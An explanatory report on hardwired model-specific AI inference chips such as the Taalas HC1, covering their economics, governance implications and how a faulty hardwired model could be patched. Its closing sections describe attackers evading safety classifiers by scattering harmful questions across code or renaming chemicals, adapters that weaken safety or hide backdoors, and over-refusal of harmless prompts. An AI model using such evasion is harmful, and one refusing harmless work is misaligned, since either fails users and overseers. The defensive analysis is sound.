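# Model-Specific Inference Chips: What They Mean for Hardware-Based AI Governance and Safety Research

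## From general-purpose chips to chips that run one model

Model-specific inference chips can run only one artificial intelligence (AI) model or one family of models. They are the extreme case of a wider trend in the computer industry, which long ran most AI on general-purpose processors and now designs more and more chips for narrower jobs. This trend matters outside the industry because some safety research depends on altering the design of AI models, and many proposals for overseeing AI depend on the chips that run it.

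### Training, inference and the cost of reading weights

The weights of a model are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour. Training sets these weights. A developer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference* distinguishes training, which changes the weights, from inference, which uses them. This difference matters for chip design because a training chip has to write new weights to memory all the time, whereas an inference chip only has to read them, and may read the same ones for months.

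Reading the weights is the slow part. A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and chips together, explains that every token requires moving all the weights from memory to the arithmetic units. On most AI chips, that memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies beside the processor.

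Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights, which occupy 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. To generate each token for a single user, a chip must read all of them from memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads at most 3,350 gigabytes a second, so each pass takes about 4.8 milliseconds and the user can receive at most about 210 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the roofline model. A chip's arithmetic rate cannot exceed the smaller of *P*, its peak rate, and *B* × *I*, where *B* is its memory bandwidth and *I* is the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. In the Llama example, the chip performs one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight, so *I* is about 1 and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

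Real chips can fall well short of this ceiling, so faster memory doesn't fully solve the problem. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of Llama 3.1 8B and two models of similar size on four Nvidia chips, with one user at a time. The L4, which has the slowest memory of the four, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth. The H100 reached only 27%. At that rate, the example above would run at about 56 tokens a second instead of 210.

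Operators reduce the problem by batching, which means serving many users each time the chip reads the weights. Batching has limits because each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far, and the chip must re-read that cache for each new token. With long texts, the cache can become larger than the weights. A chip with built-in weights would not need to fetch them, but it would still have to fetch the cache.

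Hardware trends have made the problem worse. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Unlike ordinary memory, HBM also became more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. The start-ups Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by filling very large chips with SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. Language models soon became too large for the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory.

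Among other remedies, Ma and Patterson of Google propose stacked flash memory with about ten times the capacity of HBM. Flash wears out when it is rewritten often, which rules it out for the cache but hardly matters for weights, since they don't change during inference. A designer could go further and store the weights in a form that can't be rewritten at all.

### Four degrees of specialisation

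Designers can give up more or less of a chip's flexibility to make it faster. A practical way to judge how much flexibility remains is to look at what the owner can still change after the chip leaves the factory.

A graphics processing unit (GPU), such as the H100, is a programmable processor. Its circuits, its memory and the number formats it handles at full speed are fixed, but software determines the rest. The same chip can train one model this month and run a different one the next, even one whose architecture was invented after the chip went into production. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because of this flexibility, according to Kwon (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*.

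An inference accelerator gives up some of a general-purpose chip's range, chiefly the ability to train models efficiently, and devotes its space and power to producing tokens. Such chips are recent. In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that no GPU and none of Google's own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs), was built solely for language-model inference. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that by September, Google's partner Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i, an inference chip. The owner of an inference accelerator can load new weights, swap one model for another, and even run a new architecture if programmers can express it in operations the chip handles well.

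A transformer-only chip also loads its weights from memory, so its owner can correct or replace the model as often as necessary. However, its circuits can run only transformers, the neural network design used in today's large language models. According to Lexicon Labs, the start-up Etched designed its Sohu chip this way.

In a hardwired chip, the weights are part of the circuit. The HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas, contains Llama 3.1 8B and cannot run any other model. *Hardwired*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, describes a block of rewritable memory that holds the cache and any adapters. Adapters (often called LoRA) are small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. The owner has to buy a new chip to make any change that an adapter cannot. Taalas justifies this limit by arguing that general-purpose chips carry a "programmability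 tax", the overhead of flexibility that inference does not need.

Some products do not fit a single category. Cerebras, for example, competes on inference speed, but its chips load their weights as software and can also train models.

### The market moves towards custom chips

Market statistics divide chips more coarsely, into GPUs and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for a narrow task. ASICs include both Google's TPUs, which run many different models, and chips that contain a single model. Growth in ASICs therefore shows that large buyers are moving away from the standard GPU, but it doesn't measure growth in model-specific chips.

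Nvidia, the main GPU maker, was still well ahead of other AI chip designers at the end of 2025. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by then. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity.

Servers with accelerators other than GPUs made up about 24% of spending on accelerated servers in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 11% a year earlier. These shares are calculated from the sales and growth rates in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, a release from the market research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Sales of these servers more than tripled over the year to $27.5 billion, while sales of servers with GPUs grew by 28% to $87.4 billion. The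 number of GPU servers shipped fell by 10.8%, so higher prices explain all of the growth in GPU server sales. The non-GPU category combines ASICs with FPGAs, which are chips that a customer can reconfigure.

Google accounts for much of the change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing capacity of the previous quarter's shipments. Broadcom also supplies custom chips to OpenAI and Meta. It expected AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in the following quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

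Forecasters disagree about when ASICs will outnumber GPUs. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) puts the crossover in 2027, when it expects 15.3 million of 26.0 million high-end chips to be ASICs. DIGITIMES doesn't give an ASIC share for 2026, but its growth rates imply about 46%. Sina's *Omdia：2028年AI-ASIC出货量超GPU* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects the crossover in 2028, at 10.5 million ASICs. Omdia's figure for 2028 is well below DIGITIMES's for 2027, so the two firms are evidently counting different things.

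TrendForce (2026), which counts servers instead of chips, is more cautious. In March it forecast an ASIC share of 27.8% for 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. A month later, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) lowered the 2026 share slightly, partly because Meta's in-house chip was late. Every forecast has the ASIC share rising, but the pace is too uncertain for an argument to depend on a particular year.

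Both large GPU companies have moved into more specialised designs through acquisitions. In December 2025 Nvidia acquired the assets of Groq for about $20 billion, and it has since launched an inference-only chip. In August 2026 AMD signed an agreement to buy Taalas for an undisclosed sum. Kwon reports that AMD intends to combine Taalas's technology with its own processors and GPUs in data centre systems. Hardwired chips would then work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

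### Why governments look to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The case for governing AI through hardware is that computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms and finished weights, which are information and can be copied. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that set computing power apart: it is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because a state can deny someone a chip; and quantifiable, because operations per second give a rough measure of what an owner could do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the most capable AI requires large amounts of computing power and that few companies are involved.

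A few companies dominate both the production and ownership of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A regulator with authority over a dozen firms would therefore cover most of the hardware.

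Withholding chips is only partly effective. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined arithmetic speed of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Developers can also rent capacity in another jurisdiction, as the UN board points out. More efficient algorithms weaken the approach further because they get the same result from fewer chips.

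Export control at the border is therefore only a first step, and many proposals also rely on the hardware itself. A regulator might want to know where a chip is, how much it can compute, what it is running, and how to stop it.

The UN board counts location among the properties that can be verified now or in the near future, at least coarsely. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives an estimate of capacity, but the memory bottleneck makes this estimate less reliable. Epoch AI cautions that its conversions into H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In inference, two chips with the same rated speed may produce tokens at very different rates. The measure is presumably least accurate for a hardwired chip, which fetches no weights.

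Finding out what a chip is running is harder. Cloud companies already hold billing, power and network records, and Ansari cites software that used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested that software against an operator who disguises the workload. Stronger proof would need features in the chip, such as attestation, which produces a cryptographically signed statement about the chip's identity and the software it is running.

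Mechanisms for stopping a chip are the least developed. One proposal would embed thousands of small security blocks in each chip, which would let the chip work only until its licensed allowance ran out. Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and places such on-chip metering among those that still require research. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On hardware-based verification in general, the UN board records expert opinions ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

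Ansari and the UN board both focus mainly on large training runs, as does existing law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This focus is poorly suited to a chip that cannot train anything or that contains one known model. Such a chip may be easier to oversee than a GPU, or it may fall outside rules that legislators wrote with GPUs in mind. Few published sources address this question directly, so any answer has to be partly inferred from related evidence.

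If companies fill their data centres with chips that run only today's models, will AI systems become harder to redesign, including in ways that would make them safer? And will these chips make it easier or harder for outsiders to learn where AI hardware is, how powerful it is and what it is doing, and to shut it down if necessary?

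## Taalas HC1: a language model built into a chip

Hardwired chips could slow changes to AI models, but how much depends partly on how quickly and cheaply a factory can make replacements. The best evidence comes from the HC1, which Taalas introduced in February 2026. The company was then two and a half years old and had 25 employees. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, it had raised over $200 million and spent only $30 million on research and development. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, had earlier founded Tenstorrent, another AI chip company. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic names slow responses and high costs as the two main barriers to wider use of AI, and Taalas designed the HC1 to reduce both.

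### How the chip holds the model

Factories build chips in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. A lithography machine prints each layer by projecting a pattern from a plate called a photomask. Mask ROM is read-only memory that stores data in these patterns. In its simplest form, a connection at a given position represents a one and a missing connection represents a zero. The factory sets the data when it prints the chip, and nobody can change it afterwards.

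The HC1 stores the 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B in mask ROM, and the conversation cache and any adapters in SRAM, which the chip can rewrite. Each weight sits inside the circuit that uses it, so the chip never has to fetch it from elsewhere. Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and performs the associated multiplication. He described the circuit as fully digital but kept the method secret.

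The chip generates an answer one token at a time. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which passes through the circuits for the model's first layer. These circuits multiply the numbers by the layer's weights and add up the products. The chip stores some intermediate results in the SRAM cache and reads back those of earlier tokens, so the model can take the earlier conversation into account. If the owner has loaded an adapter, the chip also reads the adapter's weights from SRAM and adds their effect. The result goes to the next layer, and the last layer's output determines the next token. That token then enters the chip, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

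Taalas claims that the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. To match that speed, a conventional chip would have to read the whole model from memory for each token. Even at three bits per weight, the model occupies 3 gigabytes, so this would require roughly 51,000 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about 15 times that of an H100. The HC1's design avoids this memory traffic. The chip has no HBM, which also matters for export controls. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* adds that it needs no stacked chips, liquid cooling or high-speed connections.

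The owner of an HC1 can still adjust the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. The owner can also change adapters, which have some uses for safety.

### Two new layers for each model

A new model needs a new chip, but SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. Both are metal layers, according to The Next Platform. Taalas works out which connections represent the new weights and orders new photomasks for those two layers. The manufacturer, TSMC, can reuse its existing masks for the others. The transistors stay in the same places, and the new wiring gives them different values.

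Two new layers of wiring are presumably enough if a developer retrains a model without altering its architecture. A different architecture might need a larger cache or operations that the transistors can't perform, and new wiring wouldn't provide either. Taalas keeps the details of the chip secret, so outsiders can't tell which architectures new wiring could support. A developer who wants to make a model safer by retraining it would probably face a shorter delay than one who wants to redesign it.

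Reports differ on what the two-month turnaround covers. The Next Platform writes that customers can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. SiliconANGLE gives roughly two months as the time to tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* describes a two-month "design cycle" from model to silicon. Manufacturing comes after tape-out and can take months, so customers may wait considerably longer than two months for working cards.

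The HC1 appeared more than a year and a half after Meta released Llama 3.1, but it was Taalas's first chip, and the company had to design every layer. The delay therefore doesn't settle how quickly Taalas can turn a new model into a chip. The first real test of that would be a second model on the same platform.

### Speed, power and quality

The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that current lithography machines can print in one piece, and has 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process, which is older than the processes it uses for the leading AI chips. Bajic puts the power consumption at about 200 watts per card and 2,500 watts for a server with ten cards.

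heise online compares the speed of the HC1 with that of other systems running the same model. Some of its figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services independently.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
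| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia |

Taalas advertises the HC1 as 73 times as fast as the H200, which matches these numbers. However, the numbers measure how quickly one user receives an answer. An operator of H200s would normally serve many users in a batch, and each chip's total output would be far higher than 230 tokens a second. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to cost. Taalas makes more modest claims about cost and power, putting the HC1 at a twentieth of the cost of GPU inference and a tenth of the power.

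Outside evidence comes mainly from journalists who tried the public chatbot that runs on the chip. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 on typical questions and nearly 20,000 on "what is 2+2?". In the same test, the chatbot answered a request for a 100-page book with a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds, or about 1,000 tokens at the displayed rate. The chatbot displayed these rates, so they are not independent measurements, but they make the claimed speed credible. The journalists did not measure power, cost or the quality of the answers. heise online noted at the launch that no third party had yet published independent measurements.

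The HC1 gains part of its speed by storing the model's weights less precisely. Llama 3.1 normally uses 16 bits for each weight. According to heise online, the HC1 combines a 3-bit format of Taalas's own with 6-bit parameters. Three bits can distinguish only eight values, and six bits only 64. Bajic's figure of four bits per transistor matches neither format. Taalas acknowledges some loss of quality compared with GPUs that run the model at higher precision, and heise online considers the effect on tasks harder than simple chat unclear. Because of the rounding, the model in the chip isn't quite the one Meta released, so anyone relying on safety tests of the original would need to repeat them on the chip.

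### What a trillion weights would require

Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards. A compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer for hobbyists. Larger models would have to be split by layer across many hardwired chips, with each card passing its result to the next. The Next Platform reports that PCI Express, the standard connection for expansion cards, is fast enough to carry these results.

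At the HC1's density of 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips. Taalas expects its next generation to hold 20 billion per chip, which would reduce that to 50. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of parameters would need only a "few tens of chips". That estimate is roughly right for a model with one trillion weights at the higher density, but a model with two trillion would need 100 chips.

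Taalas has also published performance figures for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but these are probably projections. The Next Platform guesses that running the model took about 35 cards. It would need 84 cards at the HC1's density, each with its own pair of masks, and about 35 at the next generation's density. Taalas was also still planning to let customers link cards together later in the year.

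Updating a trillion-parameter model would normally require replacing every one of its chips, because retraining tends to change weights throughout a model and each chip contains a different set of them. At 20 billion weights per chip, the model would need 50 chips. The factory would need two new masks for each, or 100 in total, and the operator would have to replace 50 cards for every copy of the model in service, but could keep the servers, power supplies and host processors. A developer might replace fewer chips by retraining only a few layers, though this would restrict what the retraining could achieve.

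The number of discarded chips could be large. The Next Platform suggests that a customer might order from a few hundred thousand to a few million chips. At 50 chips per copy, 500,000 chips would make 10,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and one full update would make all 500,000 chips obsolete.

### Two research designs

Researchers had studied the same idea on paper before Taalas showed its chip, and they published much more than Taalas did about how their designs work. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, August 2025), by a team mainly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposes a way to hardwire gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion four-bit weights. The paper first estimates what the obvious method, which gives each weight its own multiplication circuit, would require. On a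 5-nanometre process, the circuits would cover 176,000 square millimetres. The model would need more than 200 different chips, each with its own set of masks, and the masks alone would cost at least $6 billion.

Their alternative uses the fact that a four-bit weight can have only 16 values. Each artificial neuron in gpt-oss receives 2,880 inputs. Instead of multiplying each input separately, the chip has a region for each of the 16 values, and wires lead every input to the region for its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once, because

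*ax*<sub>1</sub> + *ax*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ax*<sub>n</sub> = *a*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>n</sub>).

The neuron then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The weights exist only in the routes of the wires, and the circuits take up about a fifteenth of the area.

Liu and colleagues place these wires in the upper metal layers, which cheaper lithography machines can print. The model fits on 16 chips, which share 60 of their 70 masks. This reduces the mask cost from $480 million for 16 separate sets to $65 million. Including other one-off costs, the first version would cost $184 million and each later change of weights $44.3 million. A factory could also stock half-finished wafers and add the wiring once the weights are ready. If TSMC does something similar for Taalas, that would help explain the short turnaround.

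The team did not report making the chip. They completed a layout with commercial design tools, checked it against the usual manufacturing rules, and simulated its performance. The simulated system produces 249,960 tokens a second, which Liu and colleagues put at 5,555 times the output of an H100. This comparison greatly exaggerates the advantage over a well-run GPU, because it implies that the H100 produced only 45 tokens a second. Even if an H100 had to read all 60 gigabytes of the model for every token, it could give a single user about 56 tokens a second, and with batching its total output would be much higher. The hardwired system reaches its total by working on up to 216 conversations at once, so each would receive at most about 1,160 tokens a second, which is still very fast.

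The design also differs from the HC1 in using HBM, mainly for the parts of the conversation cache that don't fit on the chip. Hardwiring the weights therefore doesn't always remove the need for HBM, especially when conversations are long.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, November 2025) proposes the second design, a hardwired chip for laptops and other consumer devices, made on a much older and cheaper 28-nanometre process. Since the designer knows every weight in advance, a few additions can replace each general-purpose multiplier. To multiply a number by 7, for example, the circuit shifts it three binary places, which needs only wires and gives eight times the number, and then subtracts the original. Li calculates that this takes 243 logic gates per weight instead of 1,180, before allowing for the extra wiring. The laptop's own processor handles the conversation cache, which would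 limit the speed to 10–20 tokens a second in practice.

Li did not manufacture a chip either. Most of the results come from a mathematical model written in Python, supplemented by two small tests on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. The hardwired version of a single neuron needed 45% less logic than the conventional one, but the hardwired version of a small complete network needed 15 times as much and did not fit on the FPGA. This is probably because a conventional circuit can reuse the same multipliers for many weights, while a hardwired one needs separate logic for each. Li concludes that the method requires custom chips, but the result also shows how much area hardwiring can take up.

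The cost estimates are even less reliable. Li calculates that storing a model with 1.1 billion weights takes 528 square millimetres, and that wiring and control circuits raise this to 850. Yet Li's final estimate is 520, less than the storage alone, and the only explanation given is "optimized synthesis". The projected price of $52 per chip depends on this final estimate. Li also did not test how accurately a model would run on the chip.

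The paper is more useful on where hardwired chips might make sense. Li recommends them for products whose model changes every one to two years, such as a tool for medical diagnosis, and advises against them for models that change monthly. Li also suggests keeping 30–40% of the weights in rewritable memory, and estimates that this would preserve 70–80% of the energy savings while allowing limited changes to the model.

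### AMD's purchase and the next chips

AMD's decision to buy Taalas gave the technology a much larger backer. In its statement of 6 August, AMD (2026) confirmed the plan for joint systems with its Instinct GPUs and said it would also integrate the technology into future accelerators. AMD did not name a Taalas chip in the statement, give a release date or explain which work each kind of chip would do.

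AMD announced on 17 November that it had completed the purchase (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, according to AMD's quarterly report, which 박 cites. Up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions, so the guaranteed part is about $1.5 billion, or 50 times what Taalas had spent on research and development by its launch. According to Futurum, AMD was also paying for the fast design process, at a time when AI agents are making it much cheaper to start a new chip design.

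Taalas's progress beyond the HC1 is less clear. At the launch, it planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on HC1 silicon in the second quarter of 2026. It planned to follow this by the end of the year with a second-generation platform, the HC2, which would have higher density and a standard 4-bit number format, and to run a leading large model across a group of HC2 chips. In August, SiliconANGLE still described the HC2 as a chip aimed at models of about 20 billion parameters. Neither AMD's statement nor 박's report mentions a finished HC2 or a second hardwired model. The evidence that the method works at scale is therefore still one small model on one chip and the price AMD was willing to pay.

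### How long a model must stay in use

A GPU can run one model after another until the hardware wears out or becomes too inefficient, whereas a hardwired chip is useful only as long as people want its model. Suppose that a group of GPUs costs *K* and lasts *L* months, and that hardwired chips can do the same work for *K*/*a*, where *a* is their cost advantage. If the model stays in use for *m* months, the GPUs cost *K*/*L* per month and the hardwired chips cost *K*/(*a* × *m*). The two are equal when

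*m* = *L*/*a*.

If GPUs last five years and Taalas's claim of a twentyfold advantage holds for the purchase price, a hardwired chip would pay for itself in three months. The payback time would be six months with a tenfold advantage, a year with a fivefold advantage, and two and a half years with a twofold advantage. Lower power consumption would shorten these times, but idle periods would lengthen them, because a hardwired chip, unlike a GPU, can't switch to other work when demand for its model falls. A hardwired chip that is busy half as much as the GPUs it replaces would take twice as long to pay for itself.

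The wait for the chips also raises the cost advantage they need, because it shortens their useful life. If a model remains competitive for a year after training and the chips take two months to arrive, they have ten months of useful life and need at least a sixfold cost advantage. If the model remains competitive for only six months, they have four months and need a fifteenfold advantage. If the two months cover only the design work and manufacturing takes another three, chips for the six-month model would have one month of useful life and need a sixtyfold advantage, three times what Taalas claims.

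Estimates of how long models last vary widely. Liu and colleagues assume that developers update the weights once a year, and calculate that their design is then 8.57 times as cost-effective as H100s over three years, compared with 12.65 times without updates. Annual updates thus remove about a third of the advantage, and the rest would be smaller if the calculation uses the same low estimate of the H100's speed. Li notes that Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after three months. The Next Platform argues that the time between major releases is growing and that users become attached to particular models, but gives no figures for either claim. heise online doubts that the approach will be economical if every new model needs its own chips.

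Volume matters as much as time, because the one-off costs are the same for one copy of the model as for thousands. Liu and colleagues' system would produce about 7.9 trillion tokens in a year at full speed. The $44.3 million update would add about $5.60 to the cost of every million tokens if an operator built only one system, but less than six cents if it built 100. Small developers would struggle to justify this expense unless they shared a popular open model with many other users.

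For a trillion-parameter model, the masks seem affordable. Liu and colleagues put the cost of masks for an update at $37 million, which covers ten layers on each of 16 chips, or about $230,000 per mask. At that price, the 100 masks for 50 Taalas chips would cost roughly $23 million, although prices on Taalas's process may differ. Kharya claims that training a model costs 100 times as much as customising a chip for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, customising chips for a model that cost $2.3 billion to train would cost $23 million, as much as the masks alone would cost by the estimate above. His comparison doesn't show whether the chips are worth buying, which depends on how much they save on inference before the next model replaces them.

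Once an operator has bought the chips, running them costs little more than electricity and space. An operator with thousands of hardwired copies would therefore have a financial reason to keep using the old model after a better or safer one appeared, even if the chips had already earned back their purchase price. This incentive is much weaker with GPUs, because the operator can load the new model onto the same hardware.

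## A fault found after manufacture: correcting and monitoring a hardwired model

An operator may keep an old hardwired model running because it is cheap, but one that turns out to be dangerous is a harder problem. Suppose a developer has built a chat model with 8 billion weights into 100,000 chips. Half are in data centres and half are in customers' devices. Six months after launch, a researcher discovers that requests phrased in a certain way make the model give detailed instructions for producing a poisonous gas.

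If the developer served the model from its own GPUs, it could return to an earlier version the same day and load corrected weights as soon as it had them. The weights in the hardwired chips can't change, so any remedy short of replacing the chips has to work around them.

### Repair by adapter

Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by large tables of weights. An adapter leaves such a table, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, so that the layer behaves as if its weights were

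*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

Here *α* is a scaling factor and *r*, the rank, is the width of the thin tables. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction but needs more memory. On a GPU, the operator can add the correction to *W* once, after which it adds no computation. A hardwired chip has to calculate the correction again for every token.

The correction also has to fit in the chip's rewritable memory. The rank-16 adapter for Llama 2 7B in *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) has 40 million weights, or 80 megabytes at two bytes each. SRAM normally uses six transistors per bit, so this adapter would take up about 3.8 billion transistors, or 7% of the HC1's total. A rank-1 adapter would need less than 0.5%. Bajic doesn't say how much memory the HC1 has for adapters.

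Experiments on GPUs suggest that adapters can correct some faults very well. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become less safe after extra training in reasoning or a specialist subject. They suspected that the models could still refuse harmful requests but the new skills suppressed this ability. When they removed the neurons most closely tied to reasoning, the refusals returned. They then trained rank-16 adapters, using every fifth layer, to imitate the altered model on harmful requests and the original model on ordinary problems. Training took 300 steps on a single GPU.

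On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, harmful answers from a reasoning model with 8 billion weights fell from 33% to 0%, while its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 88% to 87%. Harmful answers from a finance model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the HC1, fell from 47% to 3%. SafeChain, a rival method that trains adapters on about 50,000 examples, did worse, leaving the reasoning model at 27% harmful answers and cutting its mathematics score to 63%.

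Some repairs need very little memory. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full retraining did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. However, adapters did not balance safety and usefulness well on a 1.5-billion-weight chat model without special training in reasoning.

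Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain both results with a simplified linear model. If a repair has to change the model in about *D* independent directions, an adapter of rank *r* leaves an error of at least

*C*(1 − *r*/*D*),

where *C* is roughly the error before the repair. A rank-1 adapter could therefore remove at most a tenth of a fault that involved ten equally important directions. Teaching a model to refuse seems to involve very few. The other condition is that the abilities worth preserving must be spread over many directions, which may be less true of a small chat model. The fault in the hypothetical case looks like a missing refusal, so an adapter would have a good chance. A fault bound up with many of the model's abilities might need a larger adapter than the chip can hold.

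Even a successful adapter only suppresses the behaviour. The knowledge of how to make the gas remains in the hardwired weights, and the fault returns if someone removes the adapter. Attackers may also find a way around it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports tests of two safety-trained versions of a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. Both refused every direct harmful request but were less reliable when they had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments of a long text. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Full retraining isn't guaranteed to remove the knowledge either. *JPU* (2026) finds that attackers can still extract harmful material from models trained to forget it.

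Repairs may also interfere with each other. Arif and colleagues tested this with a different kind of patch, a learned prefix that takes up the space of 50 tokens at the start of every conversation. A prefix trained to reduce toxic language lowered the rate of toxic output on difficult prompts from 100% to 43%. When they trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the toxic output rate rose to 58%, even though they mixed in examples from the first task. Averaging two separately trained prefixes returned the rate to 100%. A developer with GPUs can eventually make all its corrections by retraining the full model once, but the owner of a hardwired chip would have to fit every correction made over the chip's life into the same small memory.

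Prefixes might still suit hardwired chips better than adapters. In the same study, a prefix reduced toxicity by 69% and added 2.5% inference overhead, while a rank-16 adapter reduced it by 73% and added 24%. A prefix doesn't change the layers, but the chip must accept learned numbers that don't correspond to any real token. If it accepts only ordinary tokens, the operator might be able to calculate the prefix's intermediate results on a GPU and load them into the conversation cache.

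The memory that holds a repair can also hold adapters that make the model less safe. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter training for other tasks raised the rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. *CSULoRA* (2026) notes that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety, and *LoRA-Patch* (2026) deals with adapters that contain backdoors. Many customers would presumably load their own adapters, so the developer in the hypothetical case would have to make its repair work alongside thousands of adapters it had never tested.

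### Filters around the chip

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that blocks harmful requests and answers. It doesn't depend on the chip, so an operator can update it as quickly for a hardwired model as for a model on GPUs. This would protect the 50,000 chips in data centres. The developer would have much less control over the other 50,000, especially those in devices that work offline.

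A filter works best when its developer has trained it for the specific danger. *HyperSafe* reports that Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter, missed fewer than 7% of harmful prompts on two benchmarks but 54% on a third. *HyperSafe* presents a competing method that was trained on data from the third benchmark, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Llama Guard 4's uneven results still show that an operator can't assume an existing filter will catch a newly discovered fault.

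Anthropic has tested specialised filters more thoroughly, mainly against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed for inference by 23.7%. It checked requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or told the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. The new version reads each answer together with the request that led to it.

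Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack both designs. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the new one in 226,000. The new design's rate was roughly half the old one's, though two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The team then reduced the computation needed by having a model about a third the size read everything and pass the tenth it found suspicious to the larger model. Experts outside the paid programme still broke this version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

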